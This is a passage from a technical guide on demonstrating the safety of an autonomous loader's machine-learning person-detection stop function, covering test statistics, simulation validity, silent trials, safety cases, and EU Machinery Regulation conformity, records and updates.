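However, difficult scenarios are not always the better test. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares chosen scenarios with driving that samples situations as they naturally occur, and finds that neither is always better. Suppose the loader's testers can run 300 encounters and have sorted the possible ones into ten classes, and that a flaw makes the layer fail in 10% of the encounters in one class.

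| Share of that class in real work | 300 naturally occurring encounters reveal the flaw | 30 staged encounters in each class reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% chance | 96% chance |
| 50% | Almost certain | 96% chance |

Staging is much better than ordinary work at finding rare flaws, but ordinary work quickly reveals the common flaws, which matter more for safety. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems, in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Correcting many such faults may improve safety less than correcting one common fault.

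To work out how much risk remains after testing every scenario on a list, the manufacturer also has to know how common each class of encounter is. The hypothetical network described earlier misses about one person in 10,000 in the yard's usual mix of daylight, rain and dust. Testers who ran equal numbers of encounters in all three conditions and took a simple average would get a miss rate of one in 2,500, which is four times too high. Testing only in daylight would give a rate ten times too low.

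### How many encounters are enough

If the layer missed one person in 1,000, the chance of no misses in 2,995 independent encounters would be 0.999^2995, or 5%. A manufacturer that sees no misses in that many encounters can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below one in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, it needs almost 30,000 encounters without a miss.

Testing with dummies is slow. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario with a car and a pedestrian dummy, and another half day for around 25 runs. At that pace, 2,995 runs would take 60 full days, not counting the set-up. Their equipment could not start the dummy when the car reached a given distance, so someone started it by hand after a countdown. In a loader test, starting the dummy 0.2 seconds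 early or late would change the gap by up to 1.1 m, about as much as the whole margin.

The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and typical of the yard. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several ways in which such assumptions fail:

- Failures come in clusters. Low sun, for example, can blind the loader's camera in every encounter for an hour.
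- A failure corrupts the software's internal state and makes further failures more likely.
- Conditions become harsher during the run, as when dust builds up over a shift.
- The tests are easier than real work.
- The testers overlook some failures.

The most tempting mistake is to count repeated runs as independent results. If testers run each of 100 different encounters 30 times, they have 3,000 runs. But if the layer always reacts the same way to the same encounter, they have just 100 independent results, which can show only that the miss rate is below about one in 34.

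Salako and Zhao also calculate how doubts about independence affect an assessor's confidence. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident before testing that the software fails in at most one use in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails in at most one in 10,000. If the assessor thinks that failures might cluster, the first successful tests raise the confidence they can justify, but further successes eventually lower it, because a very long run of successes increasingly suggests that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures.

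Confidence does not fall in this way if the software may contain no faults, but it has an upper limit. Suppose the assessor is initially 70% confident that there are no faults and assigns a 5% probability to clustered failures. Salako and Zhao's formula then limits the assessor's confidence to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05), or about 93%, however many tests succeed. The manufacturer could not reach 95% without other evidence, such as a proof or an inspection of how the tests were chosen.

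In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao accept that it is reasonable to treat tests as independent when uses are rare and both the system and its surroundings return to their starting state in between. They warn that ignoring even a slight correlation can, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic. The loader's testers can get closer to independence by spreading tests over many days and weather conditions and by varying the people, clothing and routes. They also need some runs without a software restart, because restarts would hide faults that build up during a shift.

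### Checking the simulation

A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight, including some that are too dangerous to stage. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can mislead. A simulator that misses failures that would happen in reality gives false confidence, while one that produces failures that would not happen sends engineers after faults that do not exist. The paper reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving, of which only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulator with realistic images may therefore have braking that has not been checked against a real vehicle.

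Fremont and colleagues compared simulation with physical tests. They built a digital copy of a test track in California and simulated a car that turns right while a pedestrian crosses and hesitates. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far he walked before hesitating and how long he hesitated. In 2% of 1,294 simulated cases, the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, which they counted as unsafe. They then chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the real track:

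| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Marginally safe | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was good at finding dangerous tests. Five of the eight runs chosen as dangerous were unsafe, which would be very unlikely if they had been picked at random from cases of which 2% were unsafe. Simulation was less reliable as evidence of safety. One of the 15 runs that should have been safe was a near miss, with a smallest distance of 1.94 m instead of the simulated 5.85 m. Even if the runs were independent, one near miss in 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

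Fremont and colleagues suggest several causes, including errors in the car's starting position, a slope missing from the simulation, different sensor data and slower or faster computers. When they repeated the same simulation five times, the car took a slightly different path each time, so the result of a single simulated run is not reliable either.

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a simulator gives the same risk estimate as reality. In their invented example, testers see 17 near misses in 500 real encounters (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The test requires 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. After the testers improve the simulator and see 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), the simulator just passes.

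The example continues with 50,000 simulated runs, which put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%, below the real estimate of 3.4%. The extra runs made the result more precise but did not remove the difference from reality. A tolerance of two percentage points would also be useless for the loader, whose acceptable miss rate is hundreds of times smaller. With misses that rare, a few hundred real encounters would probably contain none, so there would be nothing to compare.

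Engineers can learn more from the physical quantities. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a loop in which the team uses simulation to find where testing is safest, measures the real vehicle there, and compares the two under matched conditions. The comparison exposed simulator errors in sideways acceleration and roll that were physically incompatible, because a vehicle that accelerates harder sideways also rolls more. Neither data set alone would have revealed the defect. For the loader, a simulation might predict a stop 3 m from the dummy on dry ground when the real loader stops at 1.3 m. The simulation may model braking correctly but assume too short a response time, since a delay of 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5 would produce this difference.

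Simulated weather needs its own check. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) separates direct evaluation, which compares simulated conditions with real ones, from indirect evaluation, which compares how the system performs in each. For the loader, it matters more that simulated rain shortens the scanner's range as much as real rain does than that the drops look realistic.

### Running the layer silently

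In a silent trial, the layer receives real sensor data and calculates when it would brake, but its commands do not reach the brakes. A remote supervisor is too slow to protect people during the trial, so the loader needs a driver in the cab or a yard without pedestrians. The trial is meant to test the layer around people, which requires the driver.

Engineers should compare the layer's decisions with an independent record, such as yard camera recordings reviewed later. Comparing them only with the driver's braking would not reveal people whom both the layer and the driver missed. At two encounters an hour, a loader would meet 2,995 people in about 1,500 hours, or four and a half months of normal work. If 5% of these encounters happened in thick dust, there would be only 150 of them, and even with no misses they would show only that the miss rate in dust was below about one in 50.

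If the layer wrongly detected someone once in a million checks, it would cause about 54 false stops in the same 1,500 hours. That is enough to estimate the false-stop rate and find common causes. The trial also provides the real number of brake operations for the hardware calculation.

A careful driver makes the trial easier for the layer, though, because he slows down before the stockpile. The layer therefore seldom has to handle a sudden encounter at full speed, as it may later. Workers may also behave differently when they can see a driver. The recording also can't show what would have happened after the layer braked, such as whether the lorry behind would have stopped too. After the silent trial, the manufacturer therefore needs a period with the layer active, at low speed and with a driver still on board.

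### Comparing the layer with the supervisor

Langer and colleagues describe experiments that test whether human oversight works, but they report no measured results for supervisors. They also warn that, without testable standards, a company can justify almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible. The manufacturer should therefore choose the baseline, the encounters and the measure of success before the comparison begins.

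A supervisor who never looks away is too strict a baseline for judging the layer, because nobody works like that for a whole shift. The actual remote supervisor is a realistic baseline for slow dangers but too lenient for fast ones. A supervisor who needs 5 seconds to respond but has only 1.2 fails every time, so even a poor layer would do better. For fast dangers, a driver in the cab is a fairer baseline where the machine used to have one, because that is the protection the workers are losing.

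The driver sets a higher standard. If he notices someone 15 m ahead and brakes after 1.14 seconds, the average from the study of 1,143 car takeovers, and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds, the loader stops 0.3 m from the person on dry ground. The automatic layer stops it 3 m away. But the driver may already have slowed down because he saw a ladder against the stockpile and thought someone might be nearby. Comparing only reaction times would miss this and favour the layer, so testers should let drivers approach each scene normally.

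They should also test people at ordinary work, including the last hours of a shift, because supervisors who know that an emergency is coming will watch more closely. Both the person and the layer should face the same encounters. The results might look like this for 1,000 of them:

| | Supervisor acts in time | Supervisor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Layer acts in time | 420 | 573 |
| Layer does not | 5 | 2 |

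The layer succeeds in 993 encounters and the supervisor in 425, but the manufacturer should investigate the five in which only the supervisor acted. All five might involve a child behind a fence or a load about to slide off a lorry, and without the supervisor nothing would protect against those dangers.

The layer has to meet its own specification as well as outperform the supervisor, because the law requires adequate automatic protection even if the person it replaces was inadequate. Comparing the two can still support the safety case by showing which dangers the company must continue to assign to a person.

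## Making the safety case and keeping it valid

The manufacturer now has calculations, analyses and test reports for the example loader. It has to connect them in an argument that shows why the loader is safe without someone ready to intervene, and that an outsider can check. Engineers call this argument a safety case. It is a tree of claims with a statement about safety at the top. Each claim follows from the claims below it if the stated assumptions hold, and the lowest claims rest on evidence such as a brake test.

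The EU Machinery Regulation requires a technical file rather than a safety case, and the manufacturer must keep the file for at least ten years. It contains the risk assessment, the protective measures for each legal requirement and the test results. If sensor data control the safety of an autonomous machine, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits, its data and its testing. Authorities can ask for the source code or programming logic of the safety software if they need it to check compliance. A manufacturer who writes a safety case therefore already has to collect most of the evidence for it, and mainly needs to add the reasoning.

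### A safety case for the example loader

The top claim could be that while the loader drives itself in this yard, nobody has to be ready to intervene in real time to keep it from hitting a person on foot. The claim applies to a level yard, loader speeds up to 4 m/s on dry ground and 3 m/s on wet ground, and people walking at up to 1.6 m/s.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
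| The manufacturer has identified the ways in which the loader could hit someone | Inventory of the driver's tasks, STPA, near-miss reports | Events nobody thought of |
| The loader begins to stop early enough | Separation distances of 11 m (dry) and 12.6 m (wet) against a 13 m trigger; staged encounters | People who run; diesel on the ground |
| The sensors detect people in time | Scanner certificate, tests with dummies, silent trial | Thick dust; people lying below the scanner's beam |
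| The stop function rarely fails | Calculated rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour; fault injection | The risk graph gave level e, but this rate reaches only level d |
| Neither the main controller nor the supervisor can cancel the stop | Separate hardware, review of the interfaces | Shared parts that the reviewers overlooked |
| A stopped loader stays safe until someone releases it | Spring brakes, key switch, restart rules | Mechanics who do not take the key |
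| The yard stays as the manufacturer assumed | Measurements during operation | Changes that nobody measures |

The reasoning is that the loader can hit someone only if at least one sub-claim is false. An assessor can check this by imagining accidents and looking for a sub-claim that each one contradicts. For example, if the rising bucket crushes a worker beside the stationary loader, all seven sub-claims may still be true. The top claim covers only driving, so the manufacturer needs a separate case for lifting.

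In the example case, the stop function also falls short, because it needs level e without a driver but reaches only level d. Rewording the case cannot fix this, and the evidence will not support the top claim until the manufacturer changes the loader or the yard.

### What researchers conclude about safety cases

Wolny and colleagues reviewed the research in 2025 and had the impression that safety researchers agree on safety cases as the best available approach for AI and autonomous systems. Machine builders rarely use them, however. ISO 13849, IEC 61508 and TR 5469 do not cover safety cases, and Wolny and colleagues knew of no detailed example for AI in machinery. They suggest borrowing from the car industry, where UL 4600 and ISO PAS 8800 give guidance on safety cases for autonomous vehicles and AI.

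The paper also argues that safety cases could help fill a gap in the law. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act includes an argument that a machine meeting all the requirements is safe. But the paper warns that following the existing guidance on safety cases can hardly guarantee a strong argument, or one that assessors will accept. It proposes that researchers and companies build a public reference example and collect objections to it.

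Researchers have not agreed on how to structure the argument in a safety case. One popular method, AMLAS, provides patterns for safety cases about machine learning. Critics found that it can lead to several claims that something is "sufficient", where what counts as sufficient in one claim depends on another claim.

The loader has the same problem. Suppose a slower version needed only level d, and the manufacturer allowed one dangerous event in a million hours from all causes. If hardware failures use up 6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, 4 × 10⁻⁷ remains for people the sensors miss, so at two encounters an hour the sensors can miss at most one person in 5 million. If hardware failures use up 9 × 10⁻⁷, the limit is one in 20 million. An assessor cannot judge whether detection is "sufficient" without knowing the hardware figure, so the manufacturer should divide the allowance between hardware failures and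 missed detections in advance and put the numbers in the claims.

### Objections to safety cases

Test results often support a safety claim less strongly than they appear to. The silent trial of 2,995 encounters without a miss supports a miss rate below one in 1,000, but the detection claim requires one in 5 million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 15 million encounters without a miss, or almost 1,900 years of work for one loader. The manufacturer therefore needs other evidence, for example that the scanner responds to any solid object in its field and that a fence keeps people away from places it cannot cover. A safety case that lists the trial next to the claim without mentioning the gap between them is misleading, even if both statements are true.

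Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, is another danger. Engineers who set out to argue that the loader is safe may include the dummy tests it passed and explain away the one it failed. The manufacturer can counter this by asking a second team to argue that the loader is unsafe, and by recording every failed test and what engineers changed afterwards. The assessor should see both the second team's argument and the record of failed tests.

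Wolny and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, but reply that the same is true of many software engineering methods because convincing experiments are expensive. This does not show that safety cases work. A stronger reason to use them is that the manufacturer must collect the evidence anyway, and writing down the reasoning exposes gaps such as the loader's performance level.

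Wolny and colleagues also recommend checking a safety case's assumptions against data from real use and introducing machines in stages. A company would start with a few machines under close human supervision and reduce the supervision as the evidence grows. For the loader, the supervisor would at first have to be a driver in the cab, because a remote supervisor reacts too slowly.

### When the manufacturer needs a notified body

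For most machines, manufacturers assess conformity themselves, sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions. Products in Part A always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Products in Part B need one unless the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to that category and cover all the relevant requirements.

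Part A includes "self-evolving" machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, whether the maker sells them separately or builds them into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system and not the whole loader. Part B includes protective devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. For the loader, this means:

| Part of the loader | Who assesses it |
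|---|---|
| Fixed distance check that the loader's maker builds itself | The loader's maker |
| Laser scanner from a supplier | The scanner's maker if suitable standards exist, otherwise a notified body |
| Network that triggers the brakes and keeps learning in the yard | A notified body |
| Network that triggers the brakes and stops learning before sale | Open to dispute |

In Germany, the learning network would face a further obstacle. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer report in *Smart but Safe* that requirements DGUV published in 2021 rule out designs that let a continuously learning system make safety-critical decisions.

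Wolny and colleagues read "self-evolving" as covering only systems that continue to develop after sale, so a frozen network would fall outside Part A. Annex III supports this reading by referring to risks from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour. However, one ground for listing a category in Part A is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies. That uncertainty is much the same for a frozen network, which suggests that Part A should cover it too. The manufacturer cannot avoid the question by choosing an outside assessment, because the Regulation prescribes self-assessment for machines that Annex I does not list.

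It is also unclear whether Part B applies to a detector built by the loader's own manufacturer. Wolny and colleagues think that a machine with such a device built in may need outside assessment too. But Part A has a separate entry for built-in systems and Part B does not, which suggests Part B covers only devices sold separately.

They add that an AI person detector might count as high-risk under the AI Act only until a harmonised standard exists for it, because a standard would remove the need for a notified body. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakens this reading by explaining in a recital that a product containing high-risk AI need not automatically go to a notified body if its product law allows a route based on standards. But the recital concerns the product laws in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, which no longer covers machinery, so it does not settle the question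 for a loader.

### What the notified body does

A manufacturer with a Part A system can choose between three procedures:

- Type examination. The notified body examines the technical file and a specimen, and the manufacturer then ensures that every loader it builds matches the approved type.
- Full quality assurance. The notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing.
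- Unit verification, in which each machine is assessed individually. This suits a loader built for a single customer.

A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years. The manufacturer must apply for renewal 6 to 12 months before it expires, and the notified body must watch for advances in the state of the art that cast doubt on the approval. If a review shows that the certificate is no longer valid, the manufacturer must stop placing that type on the market.

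Each notification covers only certain procedures and kinds of machinery, so the total number of notified bodies would be a poor guide to whether enough of them are ready. The manufacturer should look in the Commission's public list for a body whose entry covers learned safety systems. A newly notified body cannot start work until the Commission and other member states have had two weeks to object, or two months if it has no accreditation certificate. The AI Act's new codes for notified bodies include none for machinery, so the manufacturer should also ask about the body's staff's experience with trained networks.

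### What a presumption of conformity gives

Harmonised standards cited under the Regulation give the presumption of conformity described earlier. If these standards are missing or late, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which have the same effect. A certificate under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme can support a similar presumption for the rules on protection against corruption and on control systems.

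A presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. If a member state finds that a loader presents a risk, it must demand measures, which can include a recall, even if the loader meets every requirement. A safety case that shows only compliance with the standard is therefore incomplete.

The EU's Digital Omnibus added Article 20(10) to the Machinery Regulation. This article lets manufacturers use the standards and common specifications of the AI Act until the Commission cites AI standards or adopts common specifications under the Machinery Regulation. A high-risk AI system that complies with them is presumed to conform with Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems".

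Annex III does not yet have requirements for high-risk AI, which the Commission has until August 2028 to add. On the narrow reading, Article 20(10) has little effect before then. A manufacturer could argue that the existing rules on self-evolving machines already count as such requirements, but the recital limits the provision to standards that "cover the relevant essential requirements". On either reading, EN 18286, the AI Act standard on quality management, cannot support a claim about the loader's stopping distance, and it is most useful as preparation for 2028.

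### What the loader must record

Annex III also contains recording duties that continue after the sale:

| Record | Retention | Which machines |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and data about interventions | Five years after the upload | All |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy |
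| Evidence of changes to the software or its configuration | No period stated | All |

The loader must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. If its network does not learn after sale, the one-year duty may not apply, but the manufacturer should record decisions anyway because it will need the records after an accident. At 100 bytes per check, the loader's 144 million checks a year take up 14.4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A half-megabyte picture for each check would take up 72 terabytes, so the loader should store pictures only around stops and late detections.

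The EU requires the five-year and one-year records "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks for them. A manufacturer that also wants to use such data to improve the loader should plan a separate record and check the data protection rules, because the pictures show people at work.

### Software updates

Every update can undermine part of the safety case. The manufacturer should record which software each sub-claim depends on, so that engineers know which tests to repeat. For example, a new route planner on separate hardware does not affect the claim about braking distance, but it may change how often the loader encounters people.

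A retrained network can miss fewer people overall but still fail in cases the old version handled. For example, it might miss one person in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, but now miss kneeling workers whom the old version detected. Engineers can find such failures by running both versions on the same recordings and reviewing each case in which only one of them detected a person. They can then run the new version in the background on a few loaders before letting it control the brakes.

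If the loader has a type-examination certificate, the manufacturer must inform the notified body of changes that may affect conformity and get its approval for them. Retraining the network every month would therefore be slow and expensive. A manufacturer that expects frequent updates might prefer full quality assurance, and should keep the route planner out of the certified system.

### When a modification creates a new manufacturer

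A yard company that changes its loader may take on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. This happens if the change is a substantial modification, which must meet all of these conditions:

- The company makes the change after the loader's sale or first use, and the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
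- Because of this, the loader needs either new guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or extra measures for its stability or strength.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Update that the manufacturer planned | No |
| Larger bucket that needs a counterweight to keep the loader from tipping | Yes |
| Added lifting arm that needs its own person detector, wired into the safety control system | Yes |
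| Top speed raised from 4 to 5 m/s | Perhaps not |
| Loader moved to a yard with a ramp | No, because the machine stays the same |

The higher speed is dangerous even if it does not meet the definition of a substantial modification. At 5 m/s the loader needs 14.6 m of separation on dry ground, and with the 13 m trigger it would hit a walking person at about 0.6 m/s. Moving the trigger out to 14.6 m would restore the margin without any new device, so the company could argue that the definition did not apply. The manufacturer should lock the speed setting so that the company cannot raise it.

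The ramp shows that a safety case can fail without any change to the machine. Here the yard company's duties as an employer matter more than product law. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer explain that German employers must assess the risks before they first use equipment and review the assessment regularly. Giovannone (2025), in *AI Act and Machinery Regulation*, adds that employers must have equipment checked and maintained. She writes that, under Italian case law, an employer that uses a non-compliant machine shares liability with the manufacturer unless the defect was unknown and could not have been recognised with normal diligence. A yard company would find it hard to argue that a defect met those conditions if the loader had been reporting longer stopping distances for weeks.

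### Indicators that the case no longer holds

Accidents are too rare to serve as a warning, so the manufacturer should measure the assumptions behind the case and set limits before the loader starts work. These could be the limits for the example loader:

| Assumption | What to measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at 2 m/s² on dry ground | Braking distance from 4 m/s | 5.1 m |
| Braking at 1 m/s² on wet ground | Braking distance from 3 m/s | 4.7 m |
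| Response time of 0.5 s | Time from the first sensor reading to brake pressure | 0.58 s |
| Two encounters with people an hour | Encounters in a month | 750 |
| Detection well before the trigger distance | People in open view whom the sensors first detect within 13 m | None |
| Supervisor checks before each restart | Restarts authorised within 2 seconds | 1 in 100 |

The loader needs exactly 13 m of separation, including the 1 m margin, when either braking or response is at its limit and the other is as expected. The wet braking limit is only 0.2 m above the expected 4.5 m, so a small loss of grip could push the braking distance past it. If braking and response both get worse, the loader can need more than 13 m while each value is still within its limit, so the manufacturer should also recalculate the separation distance from the latest measurements.

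The limit on encounters allows for random variation. Two encounters an hour gives about 667 a month, and chance alone would rarely take the total above 750. Real encounters cluster at shift change and on delivery days, so the manufacturer should adjust the limit after a few months of data. If moving the canteen entrance doubled the monthly total, the expected number of missed people would also double, even though the loader had not changed.

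Each limit needs a response and a person with the authority to carry it out. If the wet braking distance reaches 4.7 m, the runtime layer can lower the speed limit by itself. If the sensors are late to detect someone in open view, the yard company should take the loader out of service and send the recording to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that has reason to believe the loader no longer conforms must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities if the loader presents a risk to people.

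### Signs of a weak case

An assessor with a day to read the loader's safety case could look for these signs:

- The top claim gives no speeds, ground conditions or places.
- Claims use words such as "sufficient" or "robust" without a number.
- The manufacturer counts the supervisor as protection against dangers that leave less time than the supervisor needs.
- A certificate for hardware reliability appears as evidence that the sensors detect people.
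- The manufacturer multiplies the miss rates of two sensors without testing both in the same dust or rain.
- Testers count 30 runs of the same encounter as 30 independent results.
- The evidence comes from an older software version or a different machine.
- Every test passed, and the case lists no open doubts.
- The case covers normal driving but not set-up, repair or outside contractors. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer describe how a contractor died at Volkswagen's Baunatal plant in 2015 while setting up a robot inside its safety fence.
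- No indicator has a limit, or nobody has the authority to stop the loader when it reaches one.
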